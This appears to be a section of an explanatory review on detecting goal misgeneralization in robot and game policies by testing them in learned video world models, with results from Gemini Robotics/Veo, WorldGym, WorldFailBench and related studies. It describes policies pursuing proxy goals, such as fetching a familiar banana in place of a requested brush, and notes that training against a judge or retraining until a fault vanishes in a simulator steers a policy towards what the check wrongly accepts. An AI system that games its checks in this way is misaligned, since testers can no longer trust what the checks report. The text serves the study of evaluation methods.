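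The theorem also requires that the environment have a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent observe it fully, and that every state be reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to some partially observed environments. CoinRun violates the reachability condition because no sequence of actions turns a level with the coin at the wall into one with the coin on a ledge. The CoinRun agent also takes no instructions, so a tester cannot offer it a choice of goals.

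Not all of the conditions are necessary in practice. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's limit meaningless. The extracted models were still accurate on average as long as the agents did well on most long goals. But an average can hide errors in the few transitions that a tester cares about.

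The larger obstacle is that the theorem guarantees an accurate model only when the agent has been shown to be competent. To rely on an agent's model of levels with moved coins, a tester would first have to know that the agent achieves the goals it is given there, which is what the check is supposed to find out. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that an agent's behaviour guarantees an accurate model only for the transitions involved in goals it has demonstrably achieved. Richens and colleagues also show that handling a changed environment requires more knowledge than handling new goals in a familiar one.

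In a variation on the theorem that suits testers better, the agent acts consistently with its own expectations, true or not, and the same method recovers those expectations. A tester could then look for places where they differ from the real environment. This still assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given. If it is told to take the coin but heads for the wall because it has a different goal, a tester using this method will mistake the effects of that goal for beliefs about the world.

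## Robot policies tested in a separate video model: Gemini Robotics and Veo

Dreamer's policy trains inside its own model, so it can learn to exploit that model's errors, which a policy trained elsewhere has had no chance to do. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, December 2025) ran eight versions of a robot policy inside video generated by a separate model and compared the outcomes with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

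### How the policy runs inside the video model

The team started from Veo 2, a Google DeepMind text-to-video model already trained on a large collection of videos and images. They trained it further on recordings of robots doing many kinds of manipulation. The resulting simulator takes a camera picture and a sequence of future arm positions, and generates the frames that should follow.

The policies control ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. Each policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The policies learned by imitating human operators, who controlled a fleet of these robots remotely over 12 months. Training used no reward, so the intended goal is whatever the instruction asks for.

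ALOHA 2 has a camera above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. If the simulator generated the four views separately, an object could be in the gripper in one view and still on the table in another. The team therefore tiled the views into one image and trained Veo to predict all four together.

A rollout starts from one frame per camera and an instruction. The policy outputs 50 actions, which cover one second of movement. Veo generates the resulting frames, and the policy uses them to choose its next actions. The rollout ends after eight seconds, and a person watches it and marks it as a success or a failure.

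### Ranking policies in ordinary scenes

The team first used five tasks similar to those in the training data, such as putting a banana in a bowl or a snack bar in the pocket of a lunch bag. They varied the objects' positions, the surrounding clutter, the backdrop and the wording of the instruction, which sometimes contained typos or was in Spanish. They ran the resulting 80 combinations of scene and instruction both in Veo and on real robots.

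They compared the two sets of success rates with two measures. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the pairs of predicted and real rates follow a straight line:

r = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_i − x̄)² · Σ (y_i − ȳ)² )

Here x_i is the predicted success rate of policy i, y_i is its real success rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

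The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the model gets the order wrong. If the model and the real trials disagree about which of two policies is better, the violation for that pair is the difference between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero. Each policy's worst violation goes into an average:

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j violation(i, j)

Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 50% and 45% of the time, and the model predicts 50%, 20% and 25%. The model ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.05. The worst violations for the three policies are 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so the MMRV, which is their mean, is about 0.03. Swapping two policies with similar real success rates adds little to the MMRV.

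In ordinary scenes, the model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the predicted rates were lower than the real ones, and neither the correlation nor the rank violation score penalizes that. A model that predicted exactly half of every real rate would still get perfect scores of 1 for correlation and 0 for rank violation. Veo can therefore help a developer choose between policies, but its predicted rates should not be read as estimates of how often a robot will succeed.

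### Making a shift by editing a photograph

To test a policy under a shift, the team edited the overhead camera's image with NanoBanana, Google's image editor, using a written description of the change. A separately trained version of Veo then generated the other three views. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes such editing as a fast way to construct unfamiliar scenes. The tester doesn't need the new object or a three-dimensional model of it.

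The team changed the scenes in four ways: they put a red, green or blue cloth on the table, added a soft toy of about 3 to 4 inches, added one of 10 to 12 inches, or introduced an object the policy had never handled and rewrote the instruction to ask for it. They then rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could with real objects and ran five of the policies in both versions.

For Policy A, which performed best in ordinary scenes, the model predicted that the soft toys would do the least harm, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar objects the most. These predictions agreed with the real trials, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. One swapped pair with real rates 12 percentage points apart would produce that MMRV.

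The correlation is based on only four kinds of shift, though. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. The comparisons between the five policies add support, since predicted and real rates were strongly correlated for the cloth and the soft toys. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did so badly that there was little difference between them for the model to rank.

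### The pink brush and the banana

The study's closest case to goal misgeneralization is among the failures with unfamiliar objects. In one scene, the policy was told to pass a pink kitchen brush from one arm to the other and put it in a bowl, but it headed for a banana instead. The team found that the arm also steered towards a more familiar object in a significant portion of Policy A's failures with new objects.

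The evidence for this behaviour is better than the evidence for the success rates. Veo receives the arm's positions from the policy, so to show the arm approaching the banana, it only has to draw the arm where the policy sent it and keep the objects still. A grasp is much harder to predict. However, the team saw the behaviour in generated videos. The matching real trials confirm that Policy A did badly with new objects, but you can't tell from a success rate which object the arm went for.

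The policy clearly fails at the intended goal, since the brush stays out of the bowl. To call "handle the banana" a proxy goal, a tester would also have to show that the policy pursues it competently. Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task that the policy performs close to optimally in the new setting. Approaching the banana would not be enough. The arm would have to pick it up, pass it across and drop it in the bowl in most runs. If the arm hovered between objects, or took the banana in one run and a spoon in the next, the policy would be better described as confused.

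The tester would also have to show that the policy can pick up the brush when told to. A policy that can't grip the handle, or doesn't connect the words "pink brush" with the object, has a capability failure. Shah and colleagues' test is whether a little further training would fix the failure. A simpler first test is to edit the banana out of the photograph and see if the policy picks up the brush.

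In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in LIBERO, a hand-built simulator of household tasks. They kept each scene as it was in training, changed the instruction, and counted how often the robot did the new task and how often it did the old one. In scenes with objects absent from the policies' final training, the policy π0.5 completed the requested task in 6.9% of attempts and the old task in 69.6%. Finishing the wrong task that often is competent behaviour and hard to explain as confusion.

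In another set of scenes, Fang and colleagues removed the object that belonged to the old task. π0.5's success at the requested task rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so in many of its failures it had the necessary skill but the familiar object distracted it. When they gave π0.5 no instruction, it still completed the scene's usual task 51.7% of the time, compared with 96.9% when it had the instruction.

A policy that reliably takes the banana could still have a proxy goal, such as choosing the most familiar object, doing whatever task the scene usually calls for, or reaching for the place where the target usually lies. Langosco and colleagues distinguished "move right" from "go to the wall" by letting the CoinRun agent pass through the wall. The equivalent test here is to move the banana and put something else in its place.

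In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies in LIBERO by swapping the requested object with another one. Five closed the gripper almost exclusively at the object's old position. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. When the researchers left the objects in place and changed the request, three policies still went to the originally requested object. The others, including π0.5 in most attempts, went to where the newly requested object had been in training.

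They then examined π0.5's internal computations to find out why it sometimes succeeded. The instruction influences its movements by two routes, one through the parts of the image that match the object's name and a direct one that bypasses the image. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the route through the image cut this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the direct route blocked, the policy still reached objects in their usual places 199 times out of 200.

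So π0.5 could sometimes find a moved object, but it often went to the old position instead, a habit that hadn't hurt its performance in training. An unfamiliar brush has no old position, so the scene itself is the likelier reason the robot went to the banana. A tester could check this without building anything by running the policy on the photograph with the banana removed, with the banana and brush swapped, and unedited but with an empty instruction.

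Some newer robot policies generate video predicting what will happen. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes one such system and traces 13 of 20 reviewed failures in randomized scenes to how the policy processed the changed scene. In some, the predicted video didn't match what happened. In others, the policy grasped a distractor instead of the target, and the predicted video showed this, so a person watching it could have spotted the error. Testing with a separate video model covers both kinds of failure, as long as that model doesn't make the same error in processing the scene.

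### Searching for unsafe behaviour

The Gemini Robotics Team also used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour. They generated pairs of a picture and a user request, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, to filter them. They kept a pair only if the scene contained a hazard, the safe action depended on both the picture and the request, and something was ambiguous. For example, the request might not say which of several bottles to pick up, or a person might be within reach of the arms.

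The tests excluded requests that are clearly unsafe in themselves, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device. A separate filter can block those without any information about the policy. A rollout is worth running when the danger depends on how the robot carries out a reasonable request.

In the video model, when told "Quick, grab the red block!", Policy A touched a human hand next to the block while reaching for it. When asked to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, it closed the lid on the scissors, which could break the screen. The team then set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour, so both failures passed the final step of the check. The team reports examples but no failure rate, so we don't know how often Policy A would do these things.

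Whether the laptop case is goal misgeneralization depends on the training data and the policy's skills. If every laptop in the training recordings had nothing on its keyboard, "close the lid" and "close the lid without breaking anything" required the same movements, and the policy could have learned either goal. A tester could check the policy's skills by asking it to take the scissors off the keyboard. If it can, it had the skill to close the laptop safely and didn't use it; otherwise, closing the lid on the scissors may be a capability failure.

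### Where the generated videos go wrong

Veo struggles to simulate contact, especially with small objects. In one rollout, an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The team discuss the low predicted success rates alongside such flaws. A model that underrates policies wastes time on false alarms, which real trials can rule out. Some other learned simulators overrate policies, and Zhang and colleagues built WorldFailBench to test whether simulators reproduce a policy's failures.

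The eight-second limit rules out testing longer tasks. The test would miss a robot that puts the right object in the bowl and then, ten seconds in, starts on a second, unrequested object. The team lists consistent generation for a minute or more as a future milestone.

People scored every video. Running eight policies once on each of the 80 ordinary combinations gives 640 videos, or about 85 minutes of footage, which people can score by hand. A search through thousands of edited scenes would need an automatic judge, and the team plans to use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. A judge that returned only success or failure would have recorded the banana case as one more failure, so the judge would also need to record which object the arm went for and whether the robot finished a different task.

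### Judging from the first frame

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, an earlier Google DeepMind project, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a policy would do using only edited photographs from the start of an episode, without generating a rollout. An image model produced four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model picked the best one or discarded them all.

The estimate relies on how unfamiliar the edited picture looks to the policy. The policy's network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the method measures how far that list is from those of the most similar training pictures. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the picture counts as an anomaly. The predicted success rate is then

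predicted success = 1 − share of edited pictures that are anomalies

The researchers set the threshold so that the formula gives the correct success rate in ordinary conditions. For a policy that succeeds 65% of the time in those conditions, about 35% of ordinary pictures must count as anomalies. If 90 of 100 pictures with a raised table are anomalies, the predicted success rate with a raised table is 10%.

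Majumdar and colleagues tested two grasping policies under 12 changed conditions in more than 500 real trials. The predicted order of the conditions had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the real order for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 and 0.19, respectively. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height by a few centimetres would hurt one policy far more than having a person stand close by. In the real trials, the height change cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

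They then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions. Further training on these demonstrations raised success in those conditions by two to seven times and also helped with other colours of lighting and background.

The method can't detect changes that aren't visible in the image, such as a heavier object that looks the same. It is also poorly suited to goal misgeneralization. An unfamiliar image suggests some kind of failure, but it doesn't show whether the robot will drop the brush or fetch the banana. The method would probably not work at all for the CoinRun agent. If the agent's network hardly represents the coin, it will represent a level with the coin halfway along much like an ordinary level, so the method would predict success on exactly the levels that reveal the fault.

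### Paired edits and steered futures

A tester can learn more from a single picture by comparing the policy's responses to two versions of it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Leaderboard* with six self-driving policies and 246 real street scenes. They removed a pedestrian from each scene and, separately, changed the lighting to look like night. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original picture, in 8.5% of the pictures after removal, and in 89.9% after the lighting change.

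For each policy, they measured how far each edit moved its planned path for the next 2.5 seconds. Removing the pedestrian moved the path further than changing the lighting did in only 4% to 23% of scenes, depending on the policy. They also replayed the scenes at other speeds and picked out 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian in view came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Having the pedestrian in view moved the path by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

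A policy may therefore have a good safety record without responding to people. DiffusionDrive planned to cover about half the distance that a human driver did, and a car that covers less distance is less likely to hit anyone. Similarly, a CoinRun agent can touch coins just because they lie in its way. However, Yang and colleagues examined only plans. In a closed loop, a car that fails to react in one frame might still brake in the next.

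Carmakers and robotaxi companies now run such edited scenes as closed-loop video. In *X-World*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese carmaker XPeng edited a recorded drive so that a cyclist darted out from behind a nearby car, and their driving policy stopped in time. They present this as an illustration and do not compare it with a real trial. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a later relative of the system behind the CoinRun simulators. Waymo's engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the other traffic, and can simulate events the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The announcement gives no figures for how well simulated outcomes match real ones, and real data on events this rare would be hard to find.

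In all these studies, people chose the edits. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches automatically, similarly to the gradient search in the CoinRun simulator. That search changed the level, whereas StressDream keeps the opening picture and the robot's actions fixed and changes the random noise that the video model turns into a video of the future. The tester describes a bad event in words, such as "the coffee beans spill", and a vision-language model scores how clearly the video shows it. The program then adjusts the noise in small steps to raise the score, while a second term keeps the noise statistically ordinary. Without that term, the search produced implausible videos, and in a small driving test with known physics it raised many false alarms.

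The search found a failure for 94% of the recorded robot action sequences that had ended in failure, compared with 54% for ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation. Seo and colleagues then retrained π0.5 with less weight on demonstrations that failed under this search, and its success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

StressDream keeps the actions fixed, so it finds actions that could turn out badly, such as dropping an open bag from too high, but not situations in which the policy would choose a different goal. To find those, the search would have to change the opening scene and let the policy respond, which would take several minutes per video with current models.

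The search also depends on what the video model has learned. Seo and colleagues tried to steer Vista, a driving model, towards generating a collision. A version further trained on crash videos could generate one, but the original, which had not trained on collisions, could not, however strongly they steered it.

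## Learned simulators that miss failures: WorldGym and WorldFailBench

Veo's predicted success rates were too low, but other learned simulators show robots completing tasks they would fail in reality. This error is worse for a tester looking for a fault, because it leaves nothing suspicious to check in the real environment.

### How WorldGym scores a policy

Quevedo and colleagues trained a video model on recordings from nine kinds of robot and from LIBERO, and used it to score policies by a method they later named WorldGym. Rollouts in the video model often last hundreds of steps. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o judges from a sample of each rollout's frames whether the robot completed the instructed task. The policy's estimated success rate is the share of rollouts that GPT-4o judges successful.

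They compared these estimates with results in LIBERO itself. The policy they tested, OpenVLA, had produced some of the video model's training recordings, so the data covered its usual behaviour well. They then added random noise at three strengths to OpenVLA's movements, which produced behaviour the data covered poorly.

| Policy | Tasks | Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the video model |
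|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| With noise of 0.1 | All | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With noise of 0.2 | All | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With noise of 0.5 | All | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The video model underrated OpenVLA on all four task groups and overrated every noisy version. With the weakest noise, the robot succeeded in 9% of attempts in LIBERO and half of attempts in the video model. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the model is more likely to hallucinate success when the actions are unfamiliar.

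They also point out that the model ranked the three noisy policies correctly. That is only weak evidence, because the real rates of 0.09 and 0.06 have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.06 and could easily be in the opposite order. The ranking also fails when the original policy is included. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, OpenVLA without noise scores about 0.67 in LIBERO and 0.42 in the video model, below the 0.50 that the model gives the version with weak noise. The model's standard errors are about 0.15, so the noisy policy's higher score may be due to chance, but the model's scores did not show that the noise had ruined the policy.

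The later conference version of *WorldGym* (Quevedo, 2026) reports that current robot policies struggle to distinguish the shapes of objects and that deceptive facades of objects can distract them, which are the kinds of faults a tester would want to find. In a talk on *WorldGym*, Yang adds that success rates in the model correlate highly with those of real robots. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* also compares five newer world models by how closely the success rates of three policies on 17 WorldGym tasks match the real ones.

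### What agreement on success rates leaves out

A simulator's predictions can closely match real success rates even when it completely misses a particular fault. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, and the middle one fetches the wrong object in 10% of its runs. If the simulator turns all of those runs into successes, it predicts 80%, 70% and 40%. The ranking is still correct and the correlation with the real rates is 0.96, but the fault never appears in simulation.

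The problem is worse for a fault that ordinary tests never trigger. A simulator of CoinRun that moved every coin to the end wall would match the real game exactly on the original levels, whichever agent was playing.

### Why and where a policy fails

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the results of WorldFailBench, which compares how policies fail in world models with how they fail in a reference environment. They tested whether a model reproduces the reason for a failure, the stage of the task at which it happens, and the scene change that triggers it.

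They used three reference environments. RoboTwin, a hand-built simulator of two-armed robots, had 20 tasks and five policies, and LIBERO, another simulator, had ten tasks and three policies. The third was a real G1 humanoid robot, which swept up trash and collected clothes under four versions of a policy for each task. Running each combination of task and policy 50 times gave 6,900 reference runs. They tested seven world models on RoboTwin and six of them on LIBERO and the G1, after further training on recordings from each environment. They also repeated the reference runs in the two simulators to measure how much the results varied by chance.

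Experts sorted the failures into two types. In a planning failure, the robot goes for the wrong target, skips a step or does the steps in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it attempts the right step but misses the object, drops it or puts it in the wrong place. Planning failures are the closest thing in WorldFailBench to goal misgeneralization.

For each failure type, Zhang and colleagues compared the share of all runs that ended in that failure in real runs and in the model's. If a policy has planning failures in 10% of its real runs and execution failures in 30%, and the model shows 30% and 20%, the errors are 20 and 10 percentage points, averaging 15. On RoboTwin, the average error ranged from 15.9 points for the best model to 33.5 for the worst, while two sets of runs in RoboTwin itself differed by only 6.1 points. On the G1, the errors were smaller, at 9.2 to 23.6 points.

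These errors could mislead a tester. In one RoboTwin task, for example, the robot had to arrange coloured blocks in a row, but it put the blue block on top of the red one. In the world model BWM, the same policy failed to pick up the red block. A tester who saw only the generated video would have recorded a capability failure, and might not have run the real trial that showed the wrong arrangement.

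The opposite also happened. In the reference run, a robot collecting clothes grasped the cloth and dropped it, but in the generated run it reached for the basket. The generated run would suggest that the robot had the wrong goal, when it only had a weak grip. Some rollouts were faithful. For example, a policy that should have hit a block with a hammer moved the block directly in both RoboTwin and the model Ctrl-World.

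A learned simulator that tracks policies' success rates may still not reproduce their failures, and this is clearest when failures are broken down by task stage. The model DW05 tracked success rates best, with a correlation of 0.597, but its correlation was 0.052 for how often each policy failed at each stage. The seven models ranged from −0.123 to 0.095 on this second measure, compared with 0.903 for repeated runs in RoboTwin.

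In one task, for example, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. The policy FastWAM failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of reference runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In the model DreamDojo, the same failures occurred in 6% and 46% of runs. A developer relying on DreamDojo would have worked on placing blocks, although grasping was the more common failure in the reference runs.

### The change of scene that causes failure

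The tests of failure boundaries are the closest to moving the coin in CoinRun. In RoboTwin and LIBERO, Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. For each simulator, they chose 60 pairs of neighbouring scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then measured the reference success rates again with new runs, so that chance results in the first runs would not exaggerate the difference.

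For a pair of scenes x_i and x_j, the change in success is

Δ(i, j) = S(x_i) − S(x_j)

where S is the success rate in either the reference environment or the world model. Order accuracy is the share of pairs in which the world model's success rate changes in the right direction:

OA = (1/|B|) Σ 1[Δ_ref(i, j) · Δ_wm(i, j) > 0]

Here B is the set of pairs, and the bracket counts 1 if the two changes have the same sign and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts no change gets 0 for that pair. Gap error is the average distance between the two changes:

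GE = (1/|B|) Σ |Δ_ref(i, j) − Δ_wm(i, j)|

In one RoboTwin pair, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut a policy's real success rate from 100% to 0%. Two world models predicted a fall of 20 points, so each ranked the two angles correctly but had a gap error of 0.8. Four others predicted that success would rise, and one predicted no change.

The table gives the range across the seven models on RoboTwin, with repeated runs in RoboTwin for comparison.

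| Change to the object | Order accuracy, world models | Order accuracy, repeated runs | Gap error, world models | Gap error, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.491–0.685 | 1.000 | 0.459–0.587 | 0.005 |
| Orientation | 0.256–0.590 | 0.950 | 0.492–0.719 | 0.010 |
| Size | 0.288–0.758 | 1.000 | 0.500–0.648 | 0.020 |

Guessing the direction at random would give an order accuracy of about 0.5. Many of the models did worse, partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. No model was best at everything. Ctrl-World had the highest order accuracy for size (0.758) but only 0.359 for orientation, so a simulator that works for one kind of shift may not work for another.

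In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), covering seven models on 60 pairs each, the model understated how much the success rate changed. Zhang and colleagues caution that the comparisons are not independent, because the models share the same pairs. The choice of pairs also raises the figure. If success really falls from 100% to 0%, any error must be an understatement. Even so, the smallest gap error in the table is 46 points, which is enough to hide most of a serious fault.

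A model can understate a change in success while underrating the policy. On LIBERO, order accuracy was between 0 and 0.175, and some models missed the boundaries because they predicted failure everywhere. Turning a book from 40° to 50° cut real success from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles. A tester using such a model would see failure predicted in every scene and could not tell which scene causes the problem. These results come only from hand-built simulators, because Zhang and colleagues did not construct boundary pairs for the G1.

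### Actions that ought to fail

In a closed loop, a wrong image changes the policy's next action, so it is hard to tell how much of an error comes from the world model alone. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) removed the policy from the test. They took successful recordings, kept the starting image, and altered the actions so that the robot should fail, for example by weakening its grip, opening the gripper too early or tilting the wrist. They then measured how often the generated video showed the failure.

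Six model configurations received raw movement commands, which are what a robot policy produces, and showed the failure in only 12.8% to 48.7% of cases. Another six received a written description of the action and showed it in 30.8% to 87.2%, perhaps because the description made the failure explicit. Most of these percentages match a whole number of cases out of 39, which suggests about 39 cases per model, so small differences between models mean little.

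Further training on mostly successful demonstrations raised the smaller DreamDojo model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but lowered the share of failures it preserved from 48.7% to 23.1%. The initial 48.7% partly reflects incompetence, since a model that can rarely generate a completed task will also show many failures. Still, the drop supports the concern about success rates, because a developer who looked only at ordinary tasks would have thought the simulator much improved.

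### Errors made by the judge

A faithful rollout is of little use if the judge misreads it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a September survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, examined whether developers had measured the judge's errors on the kind of video it would have to judge. WorldGym's developers had not. Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on recorded videos, where it very rarely mistook a failure for a success, but WorldGym uses it on generated ones. The team behind another simulator, GE-Sim 2.0, scored one judge on both kinds of video and found a gap of eight percentage points in accuracy, which they attribute to visual errors introduced by the simulator.

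Wan and colleagues also distinguish between using a judge to rank finished policies and training a policy on its scores. The judge's occasional errors tend to average out in a ranking. Training, however, steers the policy towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts, so one small region of wrong scores can ruin the result. The same can happen when developers retrain a policy until a fault no longer appears in a simulator.

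Wan and colleagues propose scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of judges not used in training. If the policy's score rises from 40% to 80% with the training judge but only from 40% to 50% with the panel, the panel's scores support a quarter of the gain. The same comparison would work with a second simulator, provided its errors differ from the first one's.

### What a clean search is worth

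Suppose that, before any testing, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy has a proxy goal. The check finds nothing. How much the developer should relax depends on the catch rate, which is the probability that the check would have revealed a proxy goal if there were one. With p for the prior chance, c for the catch rate and no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

P(proxy goal | clean search) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

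If 300 of 1,000 such policies have a proxy goal, a check that catches 90% of them finds 270 and passes the other 30 along with the 700 sound policies, so about 4% of the 730 that pass are faulty. A check that catches 20% finds 60 and passes 240, so about 26% of the 940 that pass are faulty. That is close to the original 30%, so a developer whose policy passes has learned almost nothing from the search.

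| Catch rate | Chance of a proxy goal after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 36% | 22% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

The 36% row uses the invented figures from the opening section for finding the shift, simulating it and judging the result.

Running more rollouts helps only if each one is a separate chance to see the fault. If ten independent rollouts each have a 20% chance of showing it, there is an 89% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if a simulator moves the coin to the wall every time, none of the rollouts will show the fault.

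In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured missed failures and false alarms for a released robot world model that predicts a value for each sequence of actions. They altered successful demonstrations in LIBERO, ran them in the simulator to see which ones failed, and counted a value of 0.5 or less as a prediction of failure. On one group of tasks, the model flagged 21% of the 484 failures and 30.5% of the 1,196 successes. If a check on whole policies had these rates, a clean result would raise the chance of a proxy goal from 30% to 33%.

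On a group of longer tasks, the model flagged over 97% of failures, but it also flagged 99.7% of successes. Confirming every alarm in the real environment would remove the false ones, but on these tasks the tester would do better to pick sequences for real trials at random.

Xu and colleagues partly repaired the fault by training the model further on altered demonstrations, both failed and successful. On the first group of tasks, the model then flagged 70% of failures, but also 38% of successes. At those rates, a clean result would lower the chance that the policy had learned a proxy goal from 30% to 17%. Four separately trained versions missed between 30% and 43% of the failures. On a real robot arm, three people judged 8 of 15 generated videos of failing actions to be successes before the repair, and none after it. But the method needs real or simulated failures to learn from, and it transferred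 unevenly to other tasks.

### Why the catch rate for proxy goals is unknown

To measure the catch rate for proxy goals, researchers would need policies already shown to pursue proxy goals in the real environment, and a matching set of sound ones. Testers who did not know which were which would examine them all in the simulator, and the researchers would count how many faulty policies the testers found. No one appears to have published such a count.

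The published rates are for failures other than goal misgeneralization. The noise in WorldGym makes a policy incompetent, and the weakened grips and early releases in MiraBench and in Xu and colleagues' work are also capability failures. WorldFailBench includes wrong targets, but Zhang and colleagues point out that their labels describe what the robot visibly did and don't establish the cause inside the policy.

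The catch rate for proxy goals could be higher than these figures suggest. As with the banana, the arm's path can reveal a wrong target even when a video model draws contact badly. When Quevedo and colleagues moved a robot along one direction at a time, the generated arm followed the commands closely, although the training data contained no such sequences. The failures occurred when objects changed or disappeared during handling. In WorldFailBench, however, planning failures were only sometimes easier to reproduce than execution failures. Four of the seven models tracked differences between policies better for planning failures, and three tracked them worse.

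It could also be lower, because a proxy goal can be detected only in situations where it leads to different behavior from the intended goal, and training recordings tend to lack those situations. Any measured rate would probably be optimistic as well, since the researchers could include only proxy goals that somebody had already discovered, while the faults that matter most before a release are the ones nobody has thought of.

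CoinRun would be an easy place to start. Testing fifty faulty agents there would give the catch rate to within about 14 percentage points either way, enough to distinguish a check that catches 20% from one that catches 90%. The result would hold only for that simulator, so developers of a household robot would have to repeat the test with their own faulty robot policies.

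## Why a model can share the policy's blind spots: Push-T and MMBench2

A world model often trains on recordings of the policy it will later be used to test, or of similar policies. Skilled players do only a few of the things a game allows, so their recordings leave large gaps. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested what world models do in those gaps.

Nam and colleagues' main example is Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a T-shaped target. In the recordings, an agent far from the block almost always moves towards it. They gave models trained on these recordings a new task, Avoid-T, in which the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. They checked that the agent's positions, the block's positions and angles, and the agent's movements all fell within the range of the recordings. Only certain combinations were rare, such as being far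 from the block and moving away from it.

A planner used each model to choose the agent's actions. In each of 30 rounds, the model predicted where 300 action sequences would lead, and the planner based the next round's sequences on the best ones. With LeWorldModel, the planner succeeded in 84.7% of attempts at Push-T but 27.3% at Avoid-T, although Avoid-T only requires moving across an open board.

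### How a model can learn to ignore the action

Suppose a single policy π made all the recordings, choosing action a in situation s with probability π(a|s). Let T(s′|s,a) be the true probability that situation s′ follows. The recordings then show, on average,

T^π(s′|s) = ∫ T(s′|s,a) π(a|s) da

The integral averages over the policy's choices, so T^π no longer depends on the action. It describes what usually happens next when π is in control. A world model T̂ should learn T(s′|s,a), but where π nearly always does the same thing, the model can fit the recordings almost as well with

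T̂(s′|s,a) ≈ T^π(s′|s)

In the extreme case, π takes only one action in each situation. If a CoinRun agent always runs right on flat ground, a model that moves the character right whichever button the player presses makes no mistakes on the recordings, but it fails when a player presses left. Nam and colleagues prove that no model that ignores the action can be correct about every familiar action, because it predicts the same outcome for all of them and the real outcomes differ.

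Most policies vary their actions a little, so a model can lower its loss somewhat by using the action. Suppose the recorded agent moves right with probability p and left otherwise, and each button has a fixed effect. A model that ignores the button has to spread its prediction over both outcomes, and its average loss per step is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 0.056 when p = 0.99, so ignoring the button adds about a twelfth as much loss when the recorded agent almost always goes right.

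To see whether this happens in practice, Nam and colleagues kept the situation fixed, gave the model nine different actions, and measured how much its internal representation of the outcome changed. The representation changed less where the task had largely dictated what the recorded players did. They note that a small change doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

A simulator that ignores actions shows what the recorded policy would have done, whichever policy a tester runs in it.

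### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Suppose the recordings contain 10 agent positions, 10 block positions and 8 directions of movement. These could form 800 combinations, of which skilled play might include 100. The recordings would then cover every individual position and direction but only one in eight combinations. Two models can make the same predictions for those 100 combinations and different predictions for the other 700, so accuracy on the recordings can't show which model has learned the rules.

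Nam and colleagues made eight new tasks of this kind from four existing ones. The table gives the planner's success rates for Push-T and two of its variants. In Stack-T, the agent has to push the block onto the target upside down, so that the two shapes form a plus sign.

| World model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% |
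| DriftWorld | 43.3% | 0% | 19.3% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% |
| Three models given the true state | 89.3–92.7% | 99.3–100% | 54.0–70.7% |

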